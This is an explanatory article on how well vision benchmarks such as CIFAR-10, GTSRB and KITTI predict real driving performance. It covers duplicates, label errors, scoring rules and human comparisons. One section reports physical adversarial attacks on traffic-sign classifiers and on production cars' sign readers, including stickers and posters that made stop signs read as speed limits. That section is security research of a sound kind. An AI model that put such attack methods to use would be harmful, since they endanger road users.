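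Barz and Denzler then replaced the duplicates with new pictures from Tiny Images and retested six networks. Error rates rose by 9% to 14% in relative terms, which they misleadingly describe in their summary as a drop in accuracy. For PyramidNet on CIFAR-10, the error rate rose from 3.58% to 4.00%, a relative increase of 11.7%, while accuracy fell from 96.42% to 96.00%. Across the six networks, the error rate rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100.

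The ranking on CIFAR-100 stayed the same. On CIFAR-10 only two networks changed places, and their original scores had differed by a single image. But all six networks are large enough to memorise the whole training set. Barz and Denzler suggest that a smaller network that generalised just as well but could not memorise the duplicates would have scored lower and perhaps never been published.

Recht and colleagues made their own count and found about 800 near-copies in CIFAR-10's test set, more than twice as many. The boundary between a near-copy and a similar picture is partly a matter of taste. Even 800 explain little of the fall on the new images. If a network scores 93% overall and gets all of these 8% right, its accuracy *x* on the other images satisfies

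$$0.92\,x + 0.08 = 0.93,$$

so *x* is 92.4%. Near-copies then account for 0.6 of the eight points that such a network lost.

### Wrong labels

The remark quoted earlier that every input in MNIST and CIFAR-10 has a correct label is nearly true. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, had a network predict each test label without having seen it and flagged the images where the prediction clashed most with the given label. Five crowd workers judged whether each flagged image showed the given class, the predicted class, both or neither. An image counted as mislabelled if fewer than three of the five supported the given label.

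| Test set (10,000 images) | Flagged | Counted as mislabelled | Majority agreed on the predicted label instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 15 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 | 18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 585 | 318 |

The workers reached no majority on 32 of the 54 CIFAR-10 images, so these labels are better described as doubtful than wrong. But nobody checked the images the network had not flagged. When Northcutt and colleagues had experts review a sample of unflagged ImageNet images, 16% also had a label problem.

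A few dozen doubtful labels matter once error rates are very low. The best classifier in Recht and colleagues' table makes about 160 errors on the old test set, about 30 fewer than the runner-up. The MNIST record is nine errors, fewer than the 15 digits with doubtful labels. The record model must therefore have matched the given label on at least six of those digits, and where that label is wrong, the model's wrong answer counts as correct.

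Correcting the labels leaves model rankings on the full test sets largely unchanged. But on the mislabelled images alone, Northcutt and colleagues found that correction tends to reverse the order, because larger networks are better at reproducing the wrong labels while smaller ones more often predict the corrected labels. They conclude that VGG-11 would beat the larger VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 if the share of mislabelled images rose by five percentage points.

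The evidence for this on CIFAR-10 is weak. Only 18 images have an agreed correction, and they make up about 5% of the test set only if all but about 350 of its 10,000 images are discarded. The same pattern is much better supported on ImageNet, where 1,428 images have an agreed correction. The pattern matters for driving data with many systematic label errors, where the model with the highest test score may have achieved it partly by learning the labellers' habits.

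### Artificial noise, blur and weather

Collecting new images is slow, so researchers often alter existing ones. In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to every CIFAR-10 test image, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions include random noise, blur from motion or poor focus, artificial snow, frost and fog, and blockiness from heavy compression. Researchers train the classifier on unaltered images and usually report its average error over all 75 versions of the test set.

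CIFAR-10-C adds corruptions such as blur, noise and fog to existing test images, which makes the cause of an error easier to identify than it is with new photographs. If a classifier recognizes a truck in the original picture but calls it a ship after the picture is blurred, the blur caused the error. Recht and colleagues could not isolate a cause this way, and they still don't know what makes their new images harder. A developer can use CIFAR-10-C to see that a network handles noise but fails in fog, and then work on fog.

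The score is much weaker as an estimate of reliability. The 75 versions total 750,000 images but show only 10,000 scenes, with the same near-copies and doubtful labels as before. The average also weights all corruptions equally, regardless of how common or important they are. Suppose a classifier gets 5% of the images wrong under 14 corruptions and 60% wrong in fog. Its average error is 8.7%, which looks respectable even though the classifier is useless in fog.

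Artificial weather also only loosely resembles real weather. Fog hides distant objects more than near ones, but a filter applied to a 32 × 32 photograph has no information about distance. Rain on a real road changes reflections and puts drops on the lens. Recht and colleagues note that the drop in accuracy they saw has a different mechanism from a drop on deliberately altered images, since nobody had visibly altered theirs. Robustness to altered images need not bring robustness to newly collected ones. They also tried the new images on a network trained to resist small, deliberate pixel changes, and its result lay almost exactly on the same line as those of all the other networks.

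### Images of unfamiliar things

A classifier with ten classes always picks one of them, even for a picture of something else. One remedy is a second output that estimates how familiar the image is, so the system can ignore the answer or slow down when familiarity is low. The simplest version uses the classifier's confidence, which is the probability it gives to its top class.

CIFAR is a standard test for this. Researchers train a model on CIFAR-10, then mix its test images with those of another dataset and see whether the familiarity score separates the two. The unfamiliar images often come from CIFAR-100, because they have the same size and source as CIFAR-10's but no classes in common. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives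 100%.

*Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, by Stanislav Fort, Jie Ren and Balaji Lakshminarayanan (2021), reported raising the best AUROC from 85% to more than 96%, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar one. The network had first trained on a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. Those classes come from WordNet and almost certainly include airplanes, dogs and frogs, so the network had probably already seen many of the supposedly unfamiliar objects. The result shows that broad training helps, but it can't show how the network would react to something absent from all its training data.

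Using CIFAR-100 as the source of unfamiliar images for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 also causes problems. Barz and Denzler noticed that CIFAR-100 contains line drawings, cartoons and pictures with several objects, which CIFAR-10's rules exclude. A familiarity score can do well by picking these out, without recognising any new kind of object. And the test penalises a high familiarity score for a CIFAR-100 pickup truck, even though calling it a truck would be good enough for a car that has to brake.

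An alarm with a high AUROC can still be nearly useless on the road, because unfamiliar images are much rarer there than in the test sets, which usually contain about as many unfamiliar images as familiar ones. Suppose one image in 1,000 shows something unfamiliar, and the alarm detects 90% of these but also goes off for 5% of the familiar images. In 100,000 images it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 4,995, so fewer than one alarm in fifty would be real. If the car slowed down at every alarm, passengers would soon stop tolerating it. The false alarm rate on ordinary driving data would have to be far lower than 5%, and CIFAR can't be used to measure that rate.

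### Whether a better old score means a better new score

The linear relationship between accuracy on the old and new images is the most encouraging result in this work, because it suggests that models that improve on a benchmark also tend to improve on new images. In 2021, *Accuracy on the Line*, by John Miller and colleagues, reported a strong correlation between accuracy on familiar and shifted data for variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images, and photographs from wildlife cameras. The correlation held across different network designs, training set sizes and training times.

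Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line can arise. Each classifier has a skill *s*, and each image has a difficulty, which follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The greater the skill compared with the difficulty, the likelier a correct answer. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the accuracy on a test set works out as

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

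In this model, a new test set changes *μ* and *σ* but not any classifier's skill, so all accuracies move together and the classifiers keep their order. Applying the inverse of $\Phi$ to the accuracies puts the old and new values on a straight line. Recht and colleagues stress that the model is an illustration and not the true explanation.

The line depends on each image being equally difficult for all classifiers. Suppose one network recognises ships by the hull and another by the water around them. A ship in dry dock is easy for the first and hard for the second, so no single number describes its difficulty. If most ships in the old test set are at sea, the network that relies on water may well score higher than the other on that set but lower on ships in dry dock.

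Miller and colleagues themselves found weaker correlations for some of the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C and for images of tissue from different hospitals. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023), Damien Teney and colleagues showed that higher accuracy on familiar data can go with lower accuracy on shifted data. They argue that earlier studies could have missed this because of the models they selected. Networks that learned in much the same way probably picked up the same cues.

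In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues work out when a shifted test set can reveal that a model relies on misleading cues, such as the water around a ship. Under those conditions, accuracy on the original test set should not have a strong positive correlation with accuracy on the shifted one. Most popular benchmarks do show such a correlation, so the researchers conclude that they are poor tests of whether a model relies on misleading cues.

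The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. CIFAR-10.1 is about as mild a shift as anyone could construct, and all 34 classifiers learned from the same 50,000 images. The old ranking is good evidence for choosing between such classifiers when they will be used on similar images. It is much weaker evidence when a cue the classifiers rely on stops working, as might happen at night or with a different camera.

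Even where the linear relationship holds, its slope and intercept depend on the shift. The slope was 1.69 and the intercept −72.7 for CIFAR-10, compared with 1.11 and −20.2 for ImageNet, although the same researchers collected both sets of new images in much the same way. A developer who wanted the line for night driving would first have to label a set of night images, and could then measure the error rate directly on those images.

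## GTSRB and the reading of traffic signs in cars

The images in GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, come from a camera in a moving car, and production cars already perform its task of identifying traffic signs. Researchers can therefore compare laboratory results with the behaviour of real cars, and the two often differ. The GTSRB score does not measure much of what makes signs hard to read on the road, yet attacks that work well against laboratory networks have often failed on production cars.

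### From 2,416 signs to about 1,700

Before GTSRB, teams scored their sign readers on their own images, most of them private. One collection held 98 images of British signs and another about 36,000 of Spanish ones, so nobody could compare the results. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues write in *Man vs. Computer* that it was also unclear whether some teams had kept images of the same physical sign from appearing in both the training and the test data. A car's camera photographs a sign many times as the car approaches, so a random split would put nearly identical images in both sets, like the near-copies in CIFAR.

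Stallkamp and colleagues recorded about ten hours of video on various types of German road, always in daytime, in March, October and November 2010. They labelled 144,769 images of 2,416 physical signs in 70 classes. Each series of images of one physical sign, which they call a track, contained about 5 to 250 images, depending on the car's speed and the sign's position.

They then dropped every track with fewer than 30 images, and then every class with fewer than nine tracks. They kept 30 evenly spaced images from each remaining track. Without this last step, signs that drivers pass slowly, such as stop signs and low speed limits, would have filled the dataset with near-identical pictures. The result was 51,840 images in 43 classes, or 1,728 signs with 30 images each.

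These rules removed more than a quarter of the signs and 27 of the 70 classes. The camera took 25 images a second, so 30 images cover about 1.2 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 33 metres. A sign may be visible for less time than that because the car is fast or a lorry is in the way. A sign reader has the least time to read these signs, and GTSRB contains none of them. The rules make sense for comparing learning methods, which need enough examples of each class, but they mean that the score covers only common signs that stay in view for more than a second.

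Stallkamp and colleagues assigned whole tracks to the training or the test set, so no physical sign appears in both. The 12,630 test images show 421 signs, and a class with only nine signs contributes about two of those. The training and test images come from the same camera and the same ten hours of driving. The score therefore measures how well a classifier recognises new signs in conditions like those it was trained on.

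### The 2011 contest

The organisers held the contest in two rounds. In the first, held online, more than 20 teams labelled a test set within three days. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues report in *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark* that a few teams submitted many entries that seemed to differ only in their settings. This amounts to tuning on the test set, so the organisers set a limit of ten submissions during the round. Because teams could also have labelled the images by hand, the organisers used images that no team had seen for the second round, which took place at a conference.

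| Entry | First test set | Final test set |
|---|---|---|
| Committee of networks (IDSIA, a Swiss institute) | 98.98% | 99.46% |
| Best single person | – | 99.22% |
| People, average | 98.81% | 98.84% |
| Single convolutional network (Sermanet and LeCun) | 98.97% | 98.31% |
| Random forest of 500 decision trees | – | 96.14% |
| Linear classifier (organisers' baseline) | 96.32% | 95.68% |

(The organisers' own table gives people 99.81% in the first round. This is evidently a misprint, because LeCun (2011), in *Traffic sign recognition with multi-scale convolutional networks*, gives 98.81% and places his own 98.97% above it.)

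The winning committee combined the answers of many convolutional networks. Each network took about two hours to train and the whole committee took about 50 hours, which suggests about 25 networks. In the first round, the committee had beaten the single network by 0.01 percentage points, or about one image.

After that round, LeCun reported a new record of 99.17% on the first test set, whose labels the organisers had by then published. The record came from a larger network that used greyscale images. In the final, the team's greyscale network scored 98.31%, so its error rate was about twice the record's. Some of the difference may come from the signs in the final test set, because the organisers' linear classifier, which has very little to tune, also scored 0.64 points lower there. Each test set has only about 420 physical signs, so a few difficult ones can noticeably change the score.

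A score in the high nineties is also easier to reach than it sounds. LeCun got 97.33% from a network whose features were random instead of learned from images. The linear classifier, which needs far less computation than any of these networks, came within four percentage points of the winner.

### How people did

The average human score in the final came from 32 people, who each labelled about 400 images by clicking one of 43 buttons. Each test image went to one person. The screen showed three versions of the image: the original size, an enlargement, and an enlargement with stronger contrast. To find the best individual, the organisers gave eight people the same 500 images. They then asked the winner to label all 12,630 test images over several sessions.

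The organisers had improved the software after the first round. In the earlier version, a click moved straight on to the next image, and some people reported that a double click had labelled that image too. Part of the human error in the first round therefore came from accidental clicks.

Stallkamp and colleagues also broke down the final results by type of sign:

| Type of sign | Committee | Best person | People, average |
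|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limits | 99.47% | 98.32% | 97.63% |
| Other prohibitions | 99.93% | 99.87% | 99.93% |
| End of a restriction | 99.72% | 98.89% | 98.89% |
| Mandatory (blue) | 99.89% | 100% | 99.72% |
| Danger (triangular) | 99.07% | 99.21% | 98.67% |
| Unique designs, such as stop and right of way | 99.22% | 100% | 100% |

Overall, the committee made about 68 errors and the best person about 98. Speed limits make up a third of the images, so the percentages in the first row come to about 22 errors for the committee and 70 for the person. The committee's overall lead came from speed limits, since on all the other signs together it made more errors than the person, about 46 to 28.

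People mostly failed on small images, where the digits of a speed limit blur together. They also confused danger signs whose symbols look alike, such as the exclamation mark and the traffic light, or the winding road and the deer. The best person made none of these errors on images larger than 45 pixels, and the group as a whole made none above 75 pixels.

The committee made different errors, and more than 15% of them came from one physical sign, a yellow diamond that gives right of way. The camera had overexposed about half of that sign's images, so the yellow was mostly gone, but people easily recognised the sign by its shape. Reflections, graffiti and badly centred cropping caused a few more errors. All the programs became less accurate again on the largest images, which often contain motion blur or a doubled outline. However, there are so few images of this size that one difficult sign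 can noticeably lower the result.

### What "better than human" means here

In this contest, "better than human" means that a program classified more cropped still images correctly than one person who answered by clicking buttons and had never seen signs in this form before. Drivers see a sign in its surroundings and watch it get larger, so their last view of it is usually the clearest. The committee's advantage was in reading tiny speed limits, but a driver who can't read one yet can wait a second for the sign to get closer.

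The lead is also less certain than its p-value suggests. Stallkamp and colleagues report a p-value of 0.014, so if the two were equally good, a difference this large would occur by chance about once in 70 times. But their paired test treats all images as independent, and GTSRB has 30 images of each physical sign. The whole lead is about 30 images, the same number as for one sign. Stallkamp and colleagues write that their results survive a correction for multiple testing, but a Bonferroni correction for the four programs they compared with the best person would raise 0.014 to about 0.055, just above the usual limit of 0.05.

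The other comparisons are much clearer, because the best person beat the single network, the random forest and the linear classifier by margins that luck can't plausibly explain. In 2011, only one program was ahead of a careful person, and it had needed dozens of hours of training on graphics processors.

### Finding the sign

A car has to find a sign before it can classify it, and GTSRB tests only the classification. Stallkamp and colleagues cite a system from 2010 that did both. It handled 85.3% of signs correctly overall, although its classifier alone was more than 91% accurate.

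The same institute in Bochum published a separate benchmark for this step in 2013. For *Detection of Traffic Signs in Real-World Images*, Houben, Stallkamp and colleagues selected 900 street images with 1,206 signs and set aside 300 of the images, with 360 signs, for testing. A detector must draw a box around each sign. The box counts as correct if its intersection over union with the true box (the area the two share divided by the total area they cover) is at least 0.6. The final score combines precision, the share of reported boxes that are correct, with recall, the share of signs that the detector finds.

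Houben and colleagues remark that one might regard sign classification as solved, "given previous optimal detection". Eighteen teams entered the detection competition, and three reached a perfect score for at least one type of sign. The strongest entry got 100% for prohibitory signs, 99.91% for danger signs and 100% for mandatory signs. But it needed several seconds per image, and a car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second.

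The contest counted only three types of sign, which according to the organisers' website, *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark*, were round signs with a red border, round blue signs and triangular signs with a red border. Stop signs are octagonal, so they did not count, and a detector that reported one lost points for a false alarm.

Perfect scores on 300 images also can't show that false alarms are rare in a moving car. At the 25 images a second used for GTSRB, 300 images correspond to twelve seconds of video. A detector that raised one false alarm a minute would most likely raise none in a test of that length. The reference answers also depended on people noticing the signs, and during the contest teams found six in the training images that the organisers had not marked. Four of these were barely large enough to count, and two were well hidden.

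### Unfamiliar signs and unfamiliar conditions

Like the CIFAR-10 classifiers, a GTSRB classifier always gives one of its 43 answers. If the detector crops a round logo on the back of a van, or a real sign outside the 43 classes, the classifier still labels it as one of the 43 signs. Stallkamp and colleagues found 27 more classes in ten hours of driving and removed them from the dataset, so a classifier trained on GTSRB would misname all of those signs on the same roads. Its GTSRB score cannot include any of these errors, because the test images show only signs from the 43 classes.

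Foreign signs cause a related problem. Houben and colleagues note that 62 countries follow the Vienna Convention, which harmonises the look of road signs, so German signs resemble those in much of Europe. American speed limit signs, however, are rectangular, and American warning signs are mostly yellow diamonds. In Germany, a yellow diamond with a white border means right of way, so a classifier trained on German signs could mistake an American warning sign for a right-of-way sign.

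GTSRB also has no night images. After dark, a sign is visible mainly because it reflects the headlights, which can make it much brighter than its surroundings. Even in daylight, the winning committee misclassified the overexposed images of the right-of-way sign. The detection benchmark adds dusk and more varied weather, but it has no night images either.

### Thirty looks at one sign

The organisers shuffled the test images so that a classifier has to label each one alone. A sign reader in a car can combine successive images, which may help a lot or very little. Suppose the car takes a majority vote over the 30 images of each sign and misreads the sign only if at least 16 are misclassified. The committee's 68 errors could cause at most four misread signs out of 421, or about 1%. If no sign had more than 15 errors, the car would misread none. Both outcomes are consistent with the committee's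 published error rate of 0.54% per image.

The overexposed right-of-way sign, with about half of its images misclassified, would be a borderline case. Overexposure lasts as long as the sun stays at the same angle to the road, so taking more images does not necessarily help. As with Pai's no-entry signs, the benefit depends on whether errors are independent from one image to the next.

The contest also counted every error equally. Stallkamp and colleagues justify this by saying that each sign is equally important, however often it appears, but counting images gives frequent signs more weight. Speed limits make up a third of the score. A sign reader that failed on an entire class with only two signs in the test set would lose about half a percentage point.

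Counting all errors equally also ignores their consequences. A car that mistakes a winding-road sign for a deer warning would probably slow down anyway, but one that mistakes a stop sign for a right-of-way sign could drive into crossing traffic. Most errors in the contest confused signs of the same type. This is fairly reassuring for danger signs but much less so for speed limits, where such errors include reading a 30 as an 80.

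### Current scores and vision-language models

Scores on GTSRB have since reached the ceiling. *Advancing Autonomous Vehicle Intelligence* (2025) reports 100% accuracy for a ResNet-50 network. The figure needs some caution, because other numbers in the same work don't fit together. It gives one sign detector 100% precision, 98.0% recall and an F1 score of 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two, so it should be

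$$\frac{2\times 1.00\times 0.98}{1.00+0.98}=0.99.$$

The work attributes the low value to surplus boxes on one sign, but surplus boxes would have lowered the precision. Even if the 100% is right, GTSRB cannot distinguish between two classifiers that both reach it, though they may differ greatly at night or on a sign from one of the dropped classes.

Vision-language models might overcome the limit of 43 answers. They take an image and text as input and reply in text, so in principle they can name a sign that was not in their training data. Researchers have tested them mainly on newer sign collections, so their results cannot be compared directly with GTSRB scores.

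The scoring method in such a test can bring back the old limit. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes several of these models in a new benchmark and field experiment. For one of them, LLaVA, the researchers trained only the part that connects its image encoder to its language model. LLaVA then writes the name of a sign, and the scoring program looks for that name in a list of class names. This tests whether the model can do a classifier's job, but not how it would interpret a sign that isn't on the list.

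Models without special training get modest results. *SignReasoner* (2026) tested them on signs for directions, notices, lanes and construction sites, which often combine several arrows, symbols and pieces of text. On the part of the test that uses captions, the best model, InternVL3-78B, scored 68.0%, and a much smaller version scored 54.1%. The researchers consider even the better result far too low for practical use. These signs are harder than a GTSRB speed limit, and the models date from 2025, so stronger ones may do better. But the test measures whether a model can work out what a sign with several parts means for the driver, which GTSRB does not.

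*SignRAG* (Zhu, 2025) combines two models with a database of official sign designs. The first model describes the sign in words, a search finds the designs that best fit the description, and the second, a language model, picks one of them. The method needs no training on labelled road images, which helps when there are too many kinds of sign to photograph them all. It identified 95.58% of signs on ideal reference images and 82.45% on difficult images from real roads. Its error rate was about four times as high on the road images, even though it had not been tuned to a training set of clean pictures.

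### An altered stop sign in the laboratory

All of these scores concern ordinary signs, but someone can also alter a sign on purpose so that a network misreads it. An input changed in this way is called an adversarial example. The best-known ones on real objects are the stop signs in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017). Proofs about GTSRB networks usually cover small changes to the pixels of an image, whereas these researchers changed the sign itself.

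The researchers built two classifiers. One learned 17 common American signs from the LISA dataset and was 91% accurate. The other learned GTSRB's classes and was 95.7% accurate. They had no German stop sign to experiment on, so they replaced GTSRB's stop signs with American ones. The second classifier correctly identified 99.4% of 181 stop sign photographs they had taken themselves.

In the laboratory test, the researchers photographed each altered stop sign from 15 combinations of angle and distance, between about 1.5 and 12 metres away. For the road test, they fixed a phone to a car and filmed while driving towards the sign from about 76 metres away, at up to 32 km/h. They then had the network classify every tenth frame. An attack succeeded if the network classified the altered sign as the speed limit they had chosen in advance, which was 45 mph for the first network and 80 km/h for the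 second. They counted only positions from which the network classified the unaltered sign correctly, so that they could attribute errors to the alteration.

| Network | Alteration | Success in photographs | Success in video frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA | Printed poster over the sign | 100% | 100% |
| LISA | Stickers resembling graffiti | 66.7% | – |
| LISA | Black and white stickers | 100% | 84.8% |
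| GTSRB | Black and white stickers | 80% | 87.5% |

For the GTSRB network, 80% means 12 of the 15 photographs. The network read one of the other three as "keep right" and correctly read two as a stop sign. It had almost never misread ordinary stop signs, so its accuracy on them did not reveal this weakness. The GTSRB score clearly understates the risk from somebody who wants the network to fail.

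It is unclear how far the result extends to cars. Eykholt and colleagues had full access to the networks they attacked. They also cropped the signs by hand, in the same way for the altered and the unaltered sign, so neither network had to find the sign first. When they cropped less carefully, the GTSRB network still misread the altered sign every time, but it read the sign as the chosen speed limit in only 60% of cases. They mention a study by other researchers in which detectors withstood altered signs, and a later experiment of their own in which a detector did not.

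The attacked GTSRB network was also mediocre. Its 95.7% accuracy matches that of the organisers' linear classifier from 2011, although the comparison is approximate because the stop signs were swapped. Eykholt and colleagues still expected that an attack with high success in both the laboratory and the road test would probably work in common driving conditions. Their experiments can't establish this because none used a production car.

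### Altered signs and cars on sale

Two years later, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful attack on a commercial system. Its altered signs consistently fooled one car's sign reader under real driving conditions. This proved that such an attack is possible, but we can't tell from one system how common the weakness is.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published attacks on four production cars for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a paper they presented at the computer security conference NDSS in 2025. The attacks failed in 28 of the 30 combinations of car and attack tested. Success rates from academic networks would have greatly overstated the risk to these cars.

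Wang and colleagues think that the cars' memory for signs may explain much of the difference. Many commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they have recognised it, until the car has passed the place where it stands. Correctly reading a stop sign for a moment can therefore be enough. Suppose an attack works on 87.5% of frames, as in the drive towards Eykholt and colleagues' GTSRB sign, and the car checks ten frames. If the frames were independent, the attack would have to succeed ten times in a row, with a probability of

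$$0.875^{10}\approx 0.26.$$

The calculation is greatly simplified. Successive frames look alike, so an attack that works on one probably works on the next, and the true probability would be higher than 26%. The calculation still illustrates why an attack's success rate per frame can be a poor guide to what a car will do.

The evidence for memory as the main cause is mixed, and Wang and colleagues call it only "one potential major factor". No attack fooled the one car of their four that lacked this memory, and the only car that any attack fooled had it, so memory can't be the whole explanation. The networks in these cars also differ from those in the laboratory, and their makers do not publish them, so an attack designed for a known network may not work on them.

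The same memory can help an attacker who wants a car to detect a sign that isn't there. One wrong frame may be enough, because the system then stores the false sign. If an attack works on only 10% of frames, the probability that it succeeds at least once in ten independent frames is $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%.

This may be part of the reason for a much worse result in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025). The researchers tested two production cars with altered signs meant to make the cars report a false speed limit of 5 km/h or a false warning of children crossing. The attack succeeded in 97% of runs overall. Between runs, the researchers moved the car away and made sure it no longer had the previous sign in memory, so the 97% does not count one stored error several times.

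Their test was small, with ten drives past each arrangement on one sunny afternoon. It also used a newer attack with a different aim, so it does not contradict the 28 failures in the earlier study. But it does show that those failures do not prove production cars are safe from altered signs. The failures apply only to the attacks and the four cars that Wang and colleagues tested.

The 2025 test counted a success when the wrong sign appeared on the dashboard or the central screen. In a car that only informs the driver, a false 5 km/h limit is a nuisance. If the cruise control follows the sign reader, the same error could make the car slow down sharply in traffic. One of the two cars did not recognise stop signs at all, so altering one could not have deceived it. That car also would not have stopped for an ordinary stop sign.

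## KITTI and object detection outside Karlsruhe

KITTI tests whether a detector can find cars, pedestrians and cyclists in whole street scenes, whereas GTSRB's signs are already cropped. It is named after the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. It went online in March 2012, and teams still use it. After restoring its servers from a backup in September 2026, KITTI's maintainers asked teams to resubmit a month of results.

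### The recording car

*Are we ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Geiger, Lenz and Urtasun) describes an ordinary station wagon with two colour and two greyscale cameras on the roof. The left and right cameras sit about 54 cm apart, so software can estimate distance from the shift between their images. A spinning lidar with 64 laser beams measures more than a million points a second, out to about 100 metres. A satellite positioning unit locates the car to within 5 cm under an open sky.

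They drove this car in Karlsruhe, in the countryside and on motorways, and hired annotators to label the recordings. The annotators drew a 3D box around each object in the lidar's point cloud, using the camera image as a guide. They also noted whether the object was visible, partly hidden, fully hidden or cut off by the edge of the image. Software then projected the boxes into the camera images.

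The first tasks based on the recordings were stereo matching (measuring distance with two cameras), optical flow (how each point moves from one picture to the next), visual odometry (the car's own path) and object detection. KITTI later added road detection, tracking and other tasks, and in July 2017 it added a separate score for 3D boxes. That score matters most for driving, because a box in a flat picture does not give the distance to the object.

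### Laboratory leaders on a real street

The first result from KITTI showed that methods that rank high on one benchmark can do badly on another. Until then, researchers had mostly compared stereo methods on Middlebury, a set of 38 pictures taken in a laboratory. Geiger and colleagues ran ten methods on their street scenes and counted a pixel as wrong if its estimated shift between the left and right images was off by more than three pixels. The best method got 4.7% of the pixels wrong. Two methods that ranked high on Middlebury got 20.0% and 33.5% wrong, and 33.5% was the worst result of the ten.

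Geiger and colleagues attribute this to differences between the images. Middlebury's scenes are full of texture, so methods did well there by tracing the edges of objects precisely. Streets have large areas with little texture, such as road surfaces and plain walls, where a method has to use information from the rest of the scene. Some methods also assumed that surfaces face the camera, but road surfaces do not.

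Classifiers kept almost the same ranking on new test images for MNIST and CIFAR-10, but those images closely resembled the old ones. Geiger and colleagues instead moved from laboratory scenes to streets, which lack properties that the methods had relied on. They name only two top-ranked methods that did poorly on streets and do not compare the full rankings, so their result shows that a ranking can break down but not how often this happens.

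The averages also hide large differences between pictures. The best stereo method got less than 1% of the pixels wrong in its best picture and 21% in its worst, an inner-city scene with an overexposed wall and reflections on a camper van. The benchmark counts an estimate as right even if it is three pixels off, which is a generous tolerance for distant objects. With KITTI's cameras, a point 50 metres away shifts by only about 7.6 pixels between the left and right pictures, so an error of three pixels puts it at 36 or 82 metres.

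### How the makers picked the images

A random sample of driving would contain many nearly identical pictures of empty road. Geiger and colleagues wanted variety, so they built the detection set one image at a time. At each step they added the image *x* with the highest value of

$$\alpha\cdot \text{noc}(x)+\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}H_c(X\cup x).$$

Here $\text{noc}(x)$ is the number of unobstructed objects in the image, $X$ is the set chosen so far, and $C$ is the number of object classes. $H_c$ is the entropy of the directions in which objects of class *c* face, which is highest when all directions are equally common. The constant *α* sets the balance between the two terms. An image was therefore more likely to be selected if it showed many unobstructed objects, or objects facing in directions that were still rare in the set. No recorded sequence supplied images to both the training and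 the test set.

Choosing crowded images is a sensible way to get many useful examples from a few thousand images, but it makes the error rate on KITTI a poor estimate of the error rate on the road. The set has more than five labelled objects per image. A false alarm on an empty road can cause needless braking, but KITTI has few images of empty roads, so, like the sign detection benchmark, it can't show that false alarms are rare in a moving car.

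For the stereo and optical flow sets, Geiger and colleagues used only scenes in which nothing but the recording car moved. They sorted the images into 400 groups by distance and motion and took the most typical image from each group. They then removed scenes with bad light, such as tunnels, although a car has to cope with that light when it enters or leaves a tunnel. This left 389 images.

### From overlapping boxes to average precision

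KITTI's scoring first determines which of a detector's boxes are correct. Like the sign detection benchmark, it uses intersection over union (IoU), which compares volumes instead of areas for 3D boxes.

KITTI's *Object Detection Evaluation* lists three versions of the score. One compares boxes in the camera picture, one compares 3D boxes, and a bird's-eye version compares the boxes' outlines on the ground, ignoring height. KITTI's *Object Detection Evaluation 2012* requires an overlap of at least 70% for cars and 50% for pedestrians and cyclists. The original paper used a 50% threshold for all classes.

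For cars this is fairly strict. The average car in KITTI is 3.89 metres long and 1.62 metres wide. A box of exactly that size fails if it sits more than 69 cm too far forward or back, or more than 29 cm too far to one side.

Average precision (AP) then combines misses and false alarms in one number. A detector gives each box a confidence score, and a developer chooses the minimum score to accept. With a lower minimum, the detector finds more objects but usually raises more false alarms. Suppose a street has four cars and the detector reports five boxes. From most to least confident, these are two hits, a false alarm, another hit and another false alarm. The detector misses the fourth car.

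If the system accepts only the first two boxes, its precision (the share of accepted boxes that are correct) is 100% and its recall (the share of cars found) is 50%. If it accepts the first four, both are 75%. No setting gives a higher recall. KITTI takes the best precision available at each of 40 levels of recall, from 2.5% to 100%, and averages them. With $p(r)$ for the precision at recall *r*,

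$$\text{AP}=\frac{1}{40}\sum_{k=1}^{40}\ \max_{r\,\ge\,k/40}p(r).$$

In the example, the precision is 100% for the first 20 levels, 75% for the next ten and zero for the last ten, so the AP is about 69%. This differs from both the share of cars found (75%) and the share of boxes that are correct (60%). A detector in a car on the road also has to run at one confidence threshold, whereas AP averages over many. The AP would be the same whether the missed car was parked across the street or stopped ten metres ahead.

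Finally, KITTI sorts objects by difficulty:

| Level | Height in the picture, at least | Visibility | Cut off by the picture's edge, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 pixels | Fully visible | 15% |
| Moderate | 25 pixels | Partly hidden at most | 30% |
| Hard | 25 pixels | May be difficult to see | 50% |

Detectors are ranked by their results at the moderate level, which includes the easy objects. Objects too small or too hidden for a level do not count towards its score, whether or not the detector finds them.

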